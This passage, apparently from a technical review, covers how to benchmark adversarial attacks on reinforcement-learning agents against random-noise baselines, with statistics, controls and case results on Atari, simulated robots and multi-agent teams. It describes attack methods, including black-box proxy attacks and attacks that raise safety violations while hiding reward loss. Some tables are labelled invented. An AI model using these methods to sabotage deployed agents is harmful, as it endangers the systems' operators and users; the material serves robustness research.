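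With these settings the noise is close to a constant offset. Starting from zero with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it covers half the distance to the upper limit in about seven steps and 90% in about 22. After it settles, readings are too high by about nine-tenths of the budget on average, and the errors build up over an episode much as they do under a constant offset. On a linear score, the offset adds about $\epsilon \sum_i g_i$, which is large if most of the weights $g_i$ have the same sign and small if they cancel. An agent that fails under this family may therefore be vulnerable to a badly calibrated sensor rather than to noise in general.

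To isolate the effect of persistence, a tester can set $\mu = 0$ and choose $\sigma$ so that the noise has the same typical size as independent noise. It also helps to hold $\theta$ fixed, because if $\theta$ equals the budget, a smaller budget also makes the noise change more slowly. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the noise takes about 69 steps to move halfway to $\mu$.

The persistence of the noise also matters for agents that see several stacked frames. The tester can redraw the noise for the whole stack at every step, or add noise once to each new frame. In the second case, each frame keeps the same noise for the several steps it stays in the stack, as it would with a noisy camera.

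### Noise that breaks its budget or shifts the picture

Normal noise with a standard deviation of $\epsilon$ puts 32% of changes over the budget. On Hopper's 11 readings, at least one change is too large in 98% of draws. On stacked Atari frames, the largest of the 28,224 changes is typically about four times the budget. If the tester does not clip these draws but holds the gradient attack to the budget, the comparison favours noise. Reducing the standard deviation to $\epsilon/3$ puts 99.7% of changes inside the budget, but it cuts their typical size to a third of $\epsilon$, which favours the gradient attack. Clipping is simpler, and the tester should report the typical size that results.

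A different problem arises when the noise isn't centered on zero. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* drew its Pong noise from a uniform distribution between 0 and $\beta$, so the noise never made a pixel darker. It brightened each pixel by $\beta/2$ on average, and varied by at most $\beta/2$ around that average. The average brightening accounts for three quarters of the mean squared change.

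The agent coped with $\beta = 0.02$ and did badly at $\beta = 0.05$. It may have failed because of the random speckle, or because the whole screen was brighter than any it had trained on. Adding exactly $\beta/2$ to every pixel would help separate these explanations. If the return falls just as far, brightness is enough to cause the failure. Noise drawn from $-\beta$ to $+\beta$ mostly avoids brightening the screen, although black pixels can still only become brighter.

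### Picking the most damaging noise

Andam and colleagues report only the most damaging of the five noise families at each budget, to keep their graphs readable. This makes the baseline demanding, because a designed attack has to beat the best of five random ones. But the lowest of five averages is lowest partly by luck, so the noise will look stronger than it is if the tester uses the same episodes to choose the family and to measure its effect.

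The bias can be large. Suppose all five families are equally harmful, and returns have a standard deviation of 678 between episodes, as Zhang and colleagues found for Hopper under noise. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of $678/\sqrt{50}$, or 96 points. The lowest of five such averages is, on average, about 1.16 standard errors, or 110 points, below the true value. That is more than 40% of the 253-point loss that Zhang and colleagues measured for noise on Hopper.

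The remedy is to choose the family on one set of episodes and report only its results on a new set. Selecting the best results has also misled researchers on a larger scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined comparisons between training algorithms on 26 Atari games. Published scores put CURL ahead of an older algorithm, DER, but CURL's scores came from a protocol similar to reporting the best score reached. DER scored far above CURL under that same protocol, and the re-examination strongly favoured DER.

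Designed attacks benefit from selection as well. Zhang and colleagues tried several settings of their strongest attacks and kept the lowest reward. This is reasonable for finding the worst case, and it cannot explain gaps of thousands of points, but it could produce a small gap. If ten settings of an attack are equally effective, the lowest of their average rewards is about 1.5 standard errors below the true average, while a single noise setting gets no such advantage. In a fair comparison, both attacks are tuned on the same number of episodes and then measured on fresh ones.

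The noise should be tuned only to a limited extent. Choosing among five distributions by their effect on the return uses a little information that an attacker with no access would not have, and choosing among thousands of fixed patterns this way is a search for a structured attack. Reporting all five distributions separately avoids this problem, because readers can see both the worst result and what an attacker would achieve by choosing blindly.

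### Controls

The most basic control is the same agent without perturbation, run in the same version of the environment and preferably from the same starting states. An agent that picks actions at random provides a low reference score. In Atari research, scores are usually scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1, as Agarwal and colleagues explain. An attacker can push an agent's score below the random agent's by steering it toward the wrong actions.

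The score of a team that acts at random is a useful floor when no attack seems to hurt the trained agents. In the experiments in *SAJA*, one team of six agents averaged a reward of 33.7 without interference, while a team trained with a different algorithm on the same task averaged 311.6. Under each of three random and three gradient-based attacks, the weaker team still scored between 32.8 and 34.4. It had probably learned too little to have much to lose, so these scores alone don't show that it was robust. Comparing its score without interference to the floor would show how much it had to lose.

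The random control should also have the same form as the attack. SAJA perturbs observations and then actions, so its random control follows the same two phases with random signs. Other attacks erase readings instead of shifting them. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) blank out the readings that are most informative about an agent's teammates. Their matched control blanks out the same number at random, but they used it to train agents, not to attack them.

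If an attacker chooses when to perturb the agent, the control needs the same number of perturbations at moments chosen without the information the attacker uses. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* compared FGSM perturbations applied when the agent expected a high return, about 120 per episode, with the same kind of perturbation applied every tenth frame, about 125 per episode. Those timed by expected return did much more harm, and the difference comes from timing because the perturbation method was the same. A full comparison would also test random noise on both schedules to show whether well-timed noise is dangerous too.

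When the target is a team of agents, the choice of victims also affects how much damage an attack does. Zhu and colleagues picked the victims at random so that a convenient choice would not inflate the effect. Andam and colleagues applied the Hadamard attack's fixed pattern both to random victims and to victims chosen by a network trained on the team's observations. Choosing victims with the network lowered the return by a further 11.5% of the unattacked return on average in a food-collecting game, and by about 6% in warehouse and StarCraft tasks. An attack that chooses its victims this way therefore has an advantage over noise applied to random victims, even if its perturbations are no better.

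### Damage share and budget ratio

Two numbers summarize how noise compares with a designed attack. The damage share compares the harm at the same budget, and the budget ratio compares the budgets needed for the same harm:

$$\text{damage share} = \frac{R_0 - R_{\text{noise}}(\epsilon)}{R_0 - R_{\text{attack}}(\epsilon)}, \qquad \text{budget ratio} = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{noise}}(L)}{\epsilon_{\text{attack}}(L)}.$$

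$R_0$ is the average return without interference, $R_{\text{attack}}$ is the return under the strongest attack tried, and $\epsilon(L)$ is the smallest budget that causes a loss of $L$. On Hopper, noise lowered the return of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary agent by 253 points and the strongest attack lowered it by 2,434, so the damage share was about 10%.

The damage share can take almost any value, depending on the budget. The following invented results for a Pong agent show why.

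| Budget (thousandths) | Return under noise | Return under attack | Damage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21 | +21 | undefined |
| 2 | +21 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | +21 | −21 | 0% |
| 20 | 0 | −21 | 50% |
| 50 | −21 | −21 | 100% |

A test at a single budget could suggest that noise is harmless, if the budget is 5, or that the attack's design adds nothing, if it is 50. The budget ratio, which is the budget noise needs to cause a given loss divided by the budget the attack needs, is steadier. The attack halves the agent's margin over the minimum at a budget of 2 and noise does so at 20, so the ratio is 10. The ratio can also vary with the chosen loss, and if noise never causes that loss at any budget tested, the tester can give only a lower limit.

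Reporting the whole curve of return against $\epsilon$ solves most of these problems. The budgets should range from one so small that even the attack has no effect to one large enough for noise to bring the agent's return near the floor, if a budget that large still makes sense for the task. Readers can then get both measures from the same graph.

The curve also shows when an attack uses its budget badly. An optimal adversary never gets weaker as its budget grows, because it can still use every smaller perturbation. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, however, attacks with larger budgets did not always do more harm. Their own method was strongest at around $\epsilon = 0.06$ when two or three agents were under attack. If the return rises again at larger budgets, the tester can report, for each budget, the lowest return the attack reached at that budget or any smaller one, and should confirm that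 return on fresh episodes.

Return may not capture all of the harm. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, random noise on three of six agents lowered the average reward by only 5%, from 526 to 497, but nearly doubled the safety cost, from 66 to 129. The safety cost is a running total of how far the agents broke their safety constraints. Andam and colleagues recommend recording episode length as well, because an attack that lets a team finish its task can still do harm by making it take much longer.

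### How many episodes are enough?

Zhang and colleagues' Hopper agent averaged 3,168 without interference and 2,915 under noise, over 50 episodes each. The standard deviations between episodes were 542 and 678. With $n$ independent episodes per condition, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{542^2 + 678^2}{n}} .$$

With 50 episodes, the standard error is 123 points, so the loss of 253 points is about 2.1 standard errors. With 10 episodes, the standard error would be 274 points, and the same loss would be only 0.9 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

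Even with 50 episodes, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 10 to about 490 points, or from almost nothing to 15% of the return. The interval for the damage share is roughly 1% to 20%. If the true loss were 253 points, a repeat of the test would find a difference of at least two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 90 episodes per condition. Agarwal and colleagues advise reporting intervals and effect sizes instead of calling a result "significant" or "not significant", since failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none.

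Running more episodes makes small effects easier to detect. *SAJA* used five runs of 500 episodes. One team's average reward fell from 194.7 to 186.1 when noise was added to a single agent's observations, with standard deviations of 96 and 93. The two ranges overlap almost completely because the standard deviations describe the spread of single episodes, not the uncertainty in the averages. With 2,500 independent episodes per condition, the standard error of the difference is only 2.7, so the drop of 8.6 is more than three standard errors. With 50 episodes per condition, the same drop would have been less than half a standard error.

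Starting each noisy episode from the same state as an undisturbed one can reduce the number of episodes needed. If the returns of the paired episodes have a correlation of 0.5, the Hopper difference rises from 2.1 to 2.9 standard errors. The gain may be small when tiny differences quickly make the two episodes diverge.

Returns often do not follow a bell curve, since a Hopper episode may end early in a fall or run to the end. The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without assuming a bell curve. The tester draws 50 returns with replacement from the 50 measured ones, recomputes the average or the damage share, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but notes that it generally needs more data to give a tight interval than Student's t, a standard method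 for roughly bell-shaped data.

Testing many combinations can also produce false positives. Five families at six budgets make 30 comparisons, and with 95% intervals one or two would appear to show an effect even if the noise had none. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. Each of the 30 would then need a difference of about 3.1 standard errors, and the Hopper result would not meet that threshold.

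### An average that can hide the harm

Andam and colleagues summarize their 50 episodes with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the returns and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommended it for comparing training algorithms across many tasks. It is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean, which a few exceptional scores can dominate, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. The median can also be unaffected by total failure on nearly half of the tasks.

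In an attack on a single agent, however, the outliers may be the harm the attack causes. Suppose noise makes Hopper fall early in 10 of 50 episodes, which earn 720 each, while the other 40 earn the full 3,600. The mean drops to 3,024, but the interquartile mean stays at 3,600 because it discards every fall. A tester who uses the interquartile mean should also report the ordinary mean and the share of episodes that end in failure. A graph of the share of episodes above each score, similar to the performance profiles that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, also shows the falls.

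### Episodes and training runs

More episodes give a better estimate for the agent under test, but little information about other agents trained in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single training seed "an anecdote". Training starts from random weights and involves random exploration, so two runs of the same algorithm can produce agents with different weaknesses.

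Suppose a tester wants the average return of all agents that a training method produces. If the tester trains $K$ agents and runs $n$ episodes with each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{Kn}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between agents and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ the spread between one agent's episodes. Take 542 for the episodes, as on Hopper, and assume 500 for the agents. Fifty episodes with one agent give a standard error of 506, and 5,000 episodes with the same agent still give 500. Five episodes with each of ten agents bring it down to 176, with no more than 50 episodes in all.

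To evaluate an attack, the tester should compare each agent's score with and without noise, then average the losses. This removes differences in how skilled the agents were to begin with. The confidence interval should be calculated from the spread of losses across agents, with each agent as one data point. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals worked well with ten training runs on each of 26 games but were too narrow with three runs per game. Ten runs may not be enough for a single task, which supplies far fewer scores.

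A researcher who claims that a training method resists noise needs to train more than one agent, but a company testing the one agent it plans to deploy does not. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per task to check their defence and plotted the returns without interference and under the strongest attack, but their result for noise on Hopper comes from a single agent.

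## How much more damage than noise have structured attacks done?

On Atari games and simulated robots, the strongest structured attacks have destroyed most of an agent's return at budgets where noise usually reduced it far less. In recent tests on small tasks and on teams of agents, noise matched the structured attacks in some cases and did more harm in others.

### Atari games

The Pong agent in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* withstood noise of 0.02 but not 0.05, and it failed under FGSM with a budget of 0.001. Noise therefore needed at least 20 times the budget to make the agent fail, and perhaps 50 times or more. The agent's input was one image of 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers. If all pixels count equally, the $\sqrt d$ rule predicts a ratio of 42 for random signs and about 73 for uniform noise. The measured ratio is roughly consistent with these predictions, but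 the rule does not cover the noise used in this test, which only brightened pixels.

Well-timed FGSM perturbations harmed this agent far more than a similar number applied at fixed intervals. Another version of the attack computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine. It did as much harm as computing a new one for every frame, so a pattern that misleads this agent keeps working for at least ten frames, while noise redrawn at every frame lasts for only one.

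The experimenters then retrained the agent with either noise or FGSM perturbations on every frame, and attacked it using FGSM with budgets from 0.001 to 0.01. With enough noise in training, the agent could withstand some FGSM attacks. Retraining on FGSM seemed to work better, and protected the agent against budgets both larger and smaller than the one it had trained on. But a map of the policy's choices around a single frame was a patchwork of different actions, and retraining did not make it smoother. Harmful inputs probably remained close by, even where FGSM no longer found them. The evidence comes from one game and one attack method.

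Sun and colleagues tested more games, in 13 combinations of game and training algorithm, with 1,000 episodes per result. In 12 of the 13, noise did less than 4% of the damage of the strongest attack. On Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness step, one agent still scored +21 under noise but scored −21 under their own attack, PA-AD.

The exception was an agent trained with the DQN algorithm on the submarine game Seaquest. Noise lowered its return from 10,650 to 8,177 and PA-AD lowered it to 2,304, so noise did 30% as much damage as PA-AD. A Seaquest agent trained with a different algorithm, A2C, lost nothing to noise with ten times the budget, but PA-AD cut its return from 1,752 to 4. Both agents played the same game, so the difference must come from what each had learned.

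Not every designed attack beat noise in these games. SA-RL, an earlier learned attacker, has to choose the change to every pixel itself, and it had barely learned to attack after the same amount of training as PA-AD. On Boxing, the agent scored 94 points under SA-RL, 95 under noise and 19 under PA-AD.

The budgets in these tests were so small that noise had almost no chance of changing an action, so the results give no budget ratio.

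### Simulated robots

Walking robots have far fewer inputs than Atari agents, so the gap should be smaller. Zhang and colleagues report the average returns in the next table for agents trained without any defence. The last column is the damage share of $1/d$ that the linear calculation predicts for continuous actions.

| Task | Inputs ($d$) | No attack | Noise | Strongest attack | Damage share | Predicted share |
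|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 10% | 9% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4% | 6% |
| Humanoid | 376 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | none | 0.3% |

Each figure comes from one agent and 50 episodes per condition, too few to measure the shares precisely, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. On Humanoid the return rose under noise, probably because a few early falls lowered the undisturbed average rather than because noise helped the agent walk. Returns had a standard deviation of 1,074 in the undisturbed episodes, against 87 in the noisy ones.

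Sun and colleagues' results, also from 50 episodes per condition, fit the prediction much less well:

| Task | Inputs ($d$) | No attack | Noise | Strongest attack | Damage share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 160 | 35% | 9% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 804 | 40% | 6% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 21% | 6% |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −2,580 | 5% | 0.9% |

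The task with the most inputs again has the smallest damage share, but all four shares are about four to seven times the prediction. One reason is that the calculation leaves out falls, which end the episode for Hopper and Walker2d. Another is that the strongest attack leaves Hopper with only 160 points and can't reduce its return much further, which raises the damage share. Ant's returns can fall far below zero, so the attack has no such limit there.

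The two Hopper results also disagree. Both papers report the same undisturbed average (3,167), standard deviation (542) and budget (0.075), so both groups probably tested the same agent. Yet under noise it scored 2,915 points in one test and 2,101 in the other. The difference of 814 points is more than five standard errors, far too large for chance. The most likely cause is that the groups drew their noise from different distributions. If so, the choice of distribution changed the score by more than three times the 252-point loss that Zhang and colleagues measured.

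Sun and colleagues also tested 12 agents trained to resist attacks, one for each pairing of three training methods with the four tasks. With noise, six agents scored higher than without it, some only slightly, five lost less than 4% of their return, and one, a Hopper agent, lost 27%. The strongest attack reduced every agent's return by at least 31%. Attacks therefore still do more damage than noise after robust training, although both do less harm on most tasks.

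An attacker can do more damage than random noise without using gradients. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested five training algorithms on five simulated robots, with six random seeds and 100 episodes per seed. Perturbations that pushed each reading toward zero, and past it if the budget was large enough, generally did the most harm, followed by perturbations in random directions and then by those that pushed each reading away from zero. To carry out the most harmful of the three, the attacker needs to know only whether each reading is positive or negative.

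Liu and colleagues also ran two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, on the same agents, and return fell much more steeply with budget than it did under the simple perturbations. But they set the budgets for the simple perturbations as percentages of the readings or of their range, and took the budgets for the gradient attacks from earlier papers. They warn against comparing the two groups directly, so the experiment doesn't measure the damage from noise as a share of the damage from gradient attacks.

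### Two inputs and four inputs

With very few inputs, the $\sqrt d$ rule predicts almost no gap. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) includes two tasks that test this prediction. The paper is about a defence, but it also reports results for ordinary agents under noise and several designed attacks.

In the first task, the agent crosses a square field to reach gold while avoiding bombs. It sees only its two coordinates and moves half a unit at a time. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the gold, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 0.25, or half a step. The second task is CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright for 500 steps. The agent sees the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and the attacker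 may change each by up to 0.05. For the angle, 0.05 is about 3 degrees, and an episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees.

| Condition | Crossing the field (2 inputs, 10 agents) | CartPole (4 inputs, 5 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.1 | 500 |
| Uniform noise | 4.3 | 291 |
| PGD, ten steps | 4.1 | not tested |
| Most harmful of 32 candidates | −20.8 | 300 |
| Learned attacker | −18.1 | 300 |

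The rule fails badly on the field. With two inputs, a chosen disturbance should shift the agent's scores at most 1.4 times as far as random signs do, and at most 2.4 times as far as uniform noise does. But noise did no measurable harm, and two of the attacks turned a positive return into a large loss.

The rule compares the effects at one step, but the damage builds up over many steps. If noise causes one wrong move, the agent loses a point or two and then continues toward the gold. An attacker who causes a wrong move whenever it matters can keep the agent wandering or steer it into a bomb.

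PGD did no better than noise, although it uses the agent's gradients. It lowers the agent's rating of its best action regardless of which action replaces it, and it changed the agent's choice in only 28% of the states visited. The search over 32 candidates needs no gradient. For each candidate observation, it finds the action the agent would take and looks up how good that action is in the true state, then keeps the candidate that leads to the worst action. With only two inputs, 32 candidates cover the allowed square fairly well. An engineer who had tried only noise and PGD would have concluded that these agents were robust.

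On CartPole, noise did as much damage on average as either designed attack, which is closer to the predicted factor of at most two. But results varied widely between agents. One scored 500 under every attack, while another scored 116 under noise, 62 under the search and 406 under the learned attacker.

Taking the more harmful of the two designed attacks for each agent gives an average return of 231 and a damage share of 78% for noise. This selection somewhat favors the designed attacks, and five agents are too few to establish the ranking. A tie with noise also suggests that the search and the learned attacker may have been some way from the best attack.

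### Teams of agents

In *SAJA*, a recent paper, random signs surprisingly did more damage in most cases than a gradient attack with the same budget. The agents chase prey in a simple simulated world, in teams of three that each see 16 numbers or teams of six that each see 30. *SAJA* tested four ordinary teams, with one, two or three agents under attack. In all 12 cases, random signs on the observations lowered the reward more than 20 steps of gradient ascent on the observations did. The same happened in 10 of 15 cases with teams trained to resist attacks.

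Among the ordinary teams, the gap between noise and the gradient attack was largest in a team of three in which every agent was attacked. Its reward fell from 194.7 to 180.6 under noise but only to 189.2 under the gradient attack. That gap of 8.6 points is more than three standard errors, with 2,500 episodes per condition. Most of the other gaps are too small to be conclusive on their own, but noise did more damage than the gradient attack in every ordinary team.

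By the $\sqrt d$ rule, a chosen perturbation of 16 inputs can have up to four times the effect of random signs, but only if the attacker finds the right signs. *SAJA* also measured how far each attack moved the agents' actions, and the gradient attack on observations typically moved them less than random signs did. The attack's loss function gave almost all the weight to moving the actions, so the search did poorly at the objective it was given. The result is evidence that the attack was weak and does not show that the team was robust.

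The full *SAJA* attack also perturbs the actions, and this is where the gradients were useful. In the same team of three, random changes to the actions lowered the reward by 3.7 points, while gradient-based changes lowered it by 15.3. With both kinds of perturbation, *SAJA* lowered the reward to 175.4 and its matched random control lowered it to 177.2, a damage share of 90%. For a team of six with three victims, the damage share was 48%.

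Zhu and colleagues measured safety violations as well as reward. Six agents jointly control a simulated robotic hand that turns an object, and the attacker perturbs the observations of up to three of them with a budget of 0.06. The structured attacks include one that moves the actions as far as possible, two that follow an estimate of future safety cost or reward, and two versions of MinMax, the attack the paper introduces. MinMax chooses wrong actions for all the victims together, allowing for how their teammates might compensate.

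The table shows the safety cost with three victims, for teams trained with four algorithms. The last column is the increase in safety cost from noise divided by the increase from the strongest attack.

| Training algorithm | No attack | Noise | Strongest attack | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 98% |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 86% |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 5% |
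| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0% |

All four teams perform the same task with the same budget, so the number of inputs cannot explain why the share runs from 0% to 98%. The difference may depend on how safely each team operates without an attack, though four teams are too few to confirm this. Noise came close to the strongest attack on the two teams that already had a substantial safety cost, and did almost nothing to the two that had little or none. A team at the edge of its safety limits may cross them under any disturbance, while a team with some margin may cross them only when several errors occur together.

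The near-tie on MACPO also depends on the number of victims. Noise added 74% as much cost as the strongest attack when there was one victim and 68% as much when there were two. For HASAC-Lag, the figures were 72% and 47%.

The ranking changes again when damage is measured by lost reward. With three victims, noise lowered the reward of all four teams by 3% to 8%, more than any structured attack did. The MinMax attack guided by predicted reward raised the MACPO team's reward from 526 to 567 while nearly doubling its safety cost. That attack is meant to make agents unsafe without a visible loss of performance, which noise does poorly because the drop in reward makes the attack noticeable. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when six agents controlled a simulated HalfCheetah. Noise often made the reward collapse as the number of victims grew, while attacks guided by estimates of cost or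 reward raised the safety cost and preserved reward better.

### The authors' own attack usually wins

In most of these papers, the strongest attack is the one the authors propose. This is partly because researchers publish attacks that work, but some choices in the comparisons also favour the new method. Sun and colleagues used a separate budget for each Atari agent, and nearly all were too small for noise to have any effect. Zhu and colleagues highlight the attack with the highest safety cost among those that leave the reward at or above its undisturbed level. Noise met that condition in only 2 of 12 cases, so it could rarely be highlighted. The condition makes sense for studying hidden attacks, but it obscures how close noise came on safety cost alone.

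Noise also looks weaker over time as researchers compete to publish stronger attacks. When Sun and colleagues applied one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks to the Hopper agent, the agent scored 794 points, and noise would have had a damage share of 45%. Under PA-AD the agent scored 160, which lowered the share to 35% even though the noise had not changed. Any published damage share therefore probably overstates how much damage noise does relative to the optimal adversary.

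Some comparisons leave out noise. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* tested eight gradient-based attacks on simulated cars that had to reach a goal, drive in a circle or press buttons. The paper's method, DAPGD, did the most damage in all three tasks. With 100 iterations, it lowered the average reward by 23%, 21% and 41%.

PGD with 50 iterations lowered the reward by only 5%, 2% and 8%, and did less harm than single-step FGSM in every task. Noise caused similarly small losses on Zhang and colleagues' walking robots. The experiments had no random control, so they show that DAPGD does more damage than the other attacks, but not whether those attacks do more damage than noise. DAPGD probably does, given the size of its effect, but a few hundred episodes with random signs would have been enough to find out.

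*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more informative set of controls, with three attacks on the same HalfCheetah agent. The first perturbs the observation in a random direction. The second picks a random target action near the agent's own and uses the gradient to push the agent's action relative to it. The third uses the gradient to provoke an action that the agent's own value estimate rates poorly. Comparing the first two shows how much the attacker gains from knowing how to move the action, and comparing the last two shows how much it gains from aiming for harm.

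## What does it show if random noise breaks the agent?

An agent that fails under random noise can fail without an opponent. Venkatesh and colleagues' CartPole agents, for example, lost about two fifths of their return under uniform noise. Ordinary sensor error of that size might have the same effect, and so might a saboteur who can jam a signal but not read it.

Whether ordinary sensor error could also break the agent depends on how accurate the sensor is. On Hopper, a noise budget of 0.075 lets the reading of the torso's tilt be off by about a fifth of a degree. If noise of that size makes a robot fall and its tilt sensor is accurate only to half a degree, the robot is not ready to use. With a sensor accurate to a hundredth of a degree, the test used far more noise than the robot will normally meet. Real sensor errors may also drift or affect several readings at once, so the tester should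 repeat the test with errors recorded from the actual sensor.

A successful random attack weakens the case for designed attacks on the same agent. On CartPole, for example, two designed attacks did no more damage on average than noise. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) describes random noise as both a measure of how well an agent copes with a noisy environment and the minimum that a more sophisticated attack should achieve.

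The attack may still be well designed, since it might do the same damage with a much smaller budget. To find out, the tester can rerun it with a budget small enough that noise does little harm, or against the same agent after training it to withstand noise.

### Attacking agents that can withstand noise

Inkawhich and colleagues chose the second method. They trained DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, some with clean screens and others with uniform random noise added to the screens. Even small amounts of noise seriously harmed the agents trained on clean screens. The agents trained with noise were more robust and played about as well as the others on clean screens.

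They blamed the narrow range of training images. Atari screens lack the varied lighting, noise and partly hidden objects found in photographs, so an agent can come to depend on exact pixel values. From then on, they attacked only agents trained with noise. The following invented Pong scores show why this is the right control.

| Agent | No attack | Noise | Designed attack | Damage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
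| Trained on clean screens | +21 | −20 | −21 | 98% |
| Noise-trained | +20 | +19 | −21 | 2% |

Only the noise-trained agent's score under attack is evidence that the attack's design matters, because that agent withstands random noise of the same size. The tester still has to measure that agent under random noise at every budget used for the attack, because noise training may not have worked at the larger budgets.

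Lowering the budget would have been less suitable because Inkawhich and colleagues studied attackers who cannot read the policy's weights or play the game themselves. Such attackers often need larger budgets, so a budget small enough to make noise harmless to an ordinary agent might have made their attacks harmless too.

The attackers eavesdropped on the agent and trained a substitute network, called a proxy, on what they overheard. They then used the proxy's gradients to perturb the agent's screen at every step. The type of proxy depended on what they could overhear:

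| What the attacker overhears | What the proxy learns to predict | Damage to noise-trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Screens and actions | The agent's next action | About as much as with a copy of the agent trained on the same game |
| Screens and rewards | The reward still to come | Generally needed a larger budget to do as much |
| Screens only | The next screen | Usually less, but about as much on Breakout |

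Breakout is an exception, probably because nothing in it moves unpredictably. The next screen then depends only on the current one and the agent's action, so a network that predicts the screen has to learn how the agent plays.

Even the attacker who saw only the screens and didn't know the agents' goal could harm agents that withstood noise. The ranking of the three proxies is less certain, because each score is an average of only ten episodes. A momentum method that refines the perturbation over several steps was not much better than a single step, perhaps because it fitted the perturbation too closely to the proxy. Harmful perturbations also carry over between training algorithms, according to work by Fan and others that *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes.

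In another experiment, the attacker observed the agent's actions and rewards. It used them to predict the screen that would follow each possible action and estimate how good each screen would be for the agent, then attacked only when the estimates differed widely. Over 30,000 steps, this did much more harm than the control, which perturbed the screen at random moments.

### Other reasons for the fall in return

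Unfamiliar input is only one reason why noise might lower the return. Each of the four explanations below has its own test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has never seen such inputs | Retrain it with noise at the same $\epsilon$ | The agent performs well again |
| Some values are outside the valid range | Clip them to the range and repeat the test | Most of the loss disappears |
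| The noise hides information that the task requires | Retrain with noise at the same $\epsilon$, and give the agent more memory | Even the best-trained agents fail |
| The task is unstable | Keep the observations clean and disturb the actions instead | The return falls about as far |

**Unfamiliar inputs.** Agents can fail when an image looks unfamiliar, even if the change hides nothing. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents on one level of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The agents succeeded every time on the original level, but only 35% of the time when just the background changed. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained other agents using a random filter that changed the images' colours and textures, and also trained them to represent the filtered and original images similarly. These agents succeeded 78% of the time with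 new backgrounds.

Clipping noisy observations to the valid range can still leave impossible values. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studies simulated robots that cross a grid using a small map of their surroundings, on which every cell is 0 or 1. With a noise budget of 0.2, an empty cell can read 0.2, which is within the range but never occurs on a real map. Rounding each cell to the nearest whole number would restore the original map exactly, so no information has been lost, and a robot that fails at this budget does so because the values are unfamiliar.

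Noise can break an agent by removing information it needs for the task. If an agent trained with noise can do the task at a given $\epsilon$, enough information has survived. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be gone or training may have failed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* warns that overly strong perturbations can leave an agent with almost nothing to learn from. The tester can make training failure less likely by starting from an agent that already does the task and raising the noise gradually.

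An agent that remembers earlier readings may succeed under noise that breaks an agent that sees only the latest one, because averaging four independent readings of a quantity that barely changes halves the noise. Averaging does not remove a constant offset.

Random noise may break the agent because the task is unstable. To test this, the tester can record how much the noise changes each action, shuffle these changes, and add them to the actions of an agent with clean observations. If Hopper falls about as often as it did with noisy observations, small errors in its movements are enough to topple it. If it stays up, the noise probably did harm by causing errors at particular moments. The tester can also stop the noise after a few steps and see whether the agent recovers.

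The failure may have more than one cause. In an unstable task, for example, unfamiliar inputs may lead to a small first error, which then grows because the task is unstable.

### False reports instead of added noise

Some agents fail under random errors that no budget $\epsilon$ can describe. Nodari tested agents that use a reward machine, a diagram of the stages of a task. A detector reports events such as "the button has been pressed", and each relevant report moves the machine to another stage. The agent uses the current stage as its memory of what it has done. A false report can't be measured by $\epsilon$ because it isn't a small change to a number, and it can leave the machine in the wrong stage long after the error is over.

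The agents moved through a hallway and three rooms and could see only the room they were in. In Cookie World, they had to press a button and then find a cookie that appeared in one of two other rooms. In Keys World, they had to find two keys, open two doors and reach a goal. In Symbol World, they had to read an instruction and collect the correct symbol.

Nodari either replaced a given share of the reports with random events or randomly removed events from them. The table shows the percentage of episodes that failed, with ten agents per task and 1,000 episodes per agent. These agents had received extra rewards for progress during training and always succeeded without noise.

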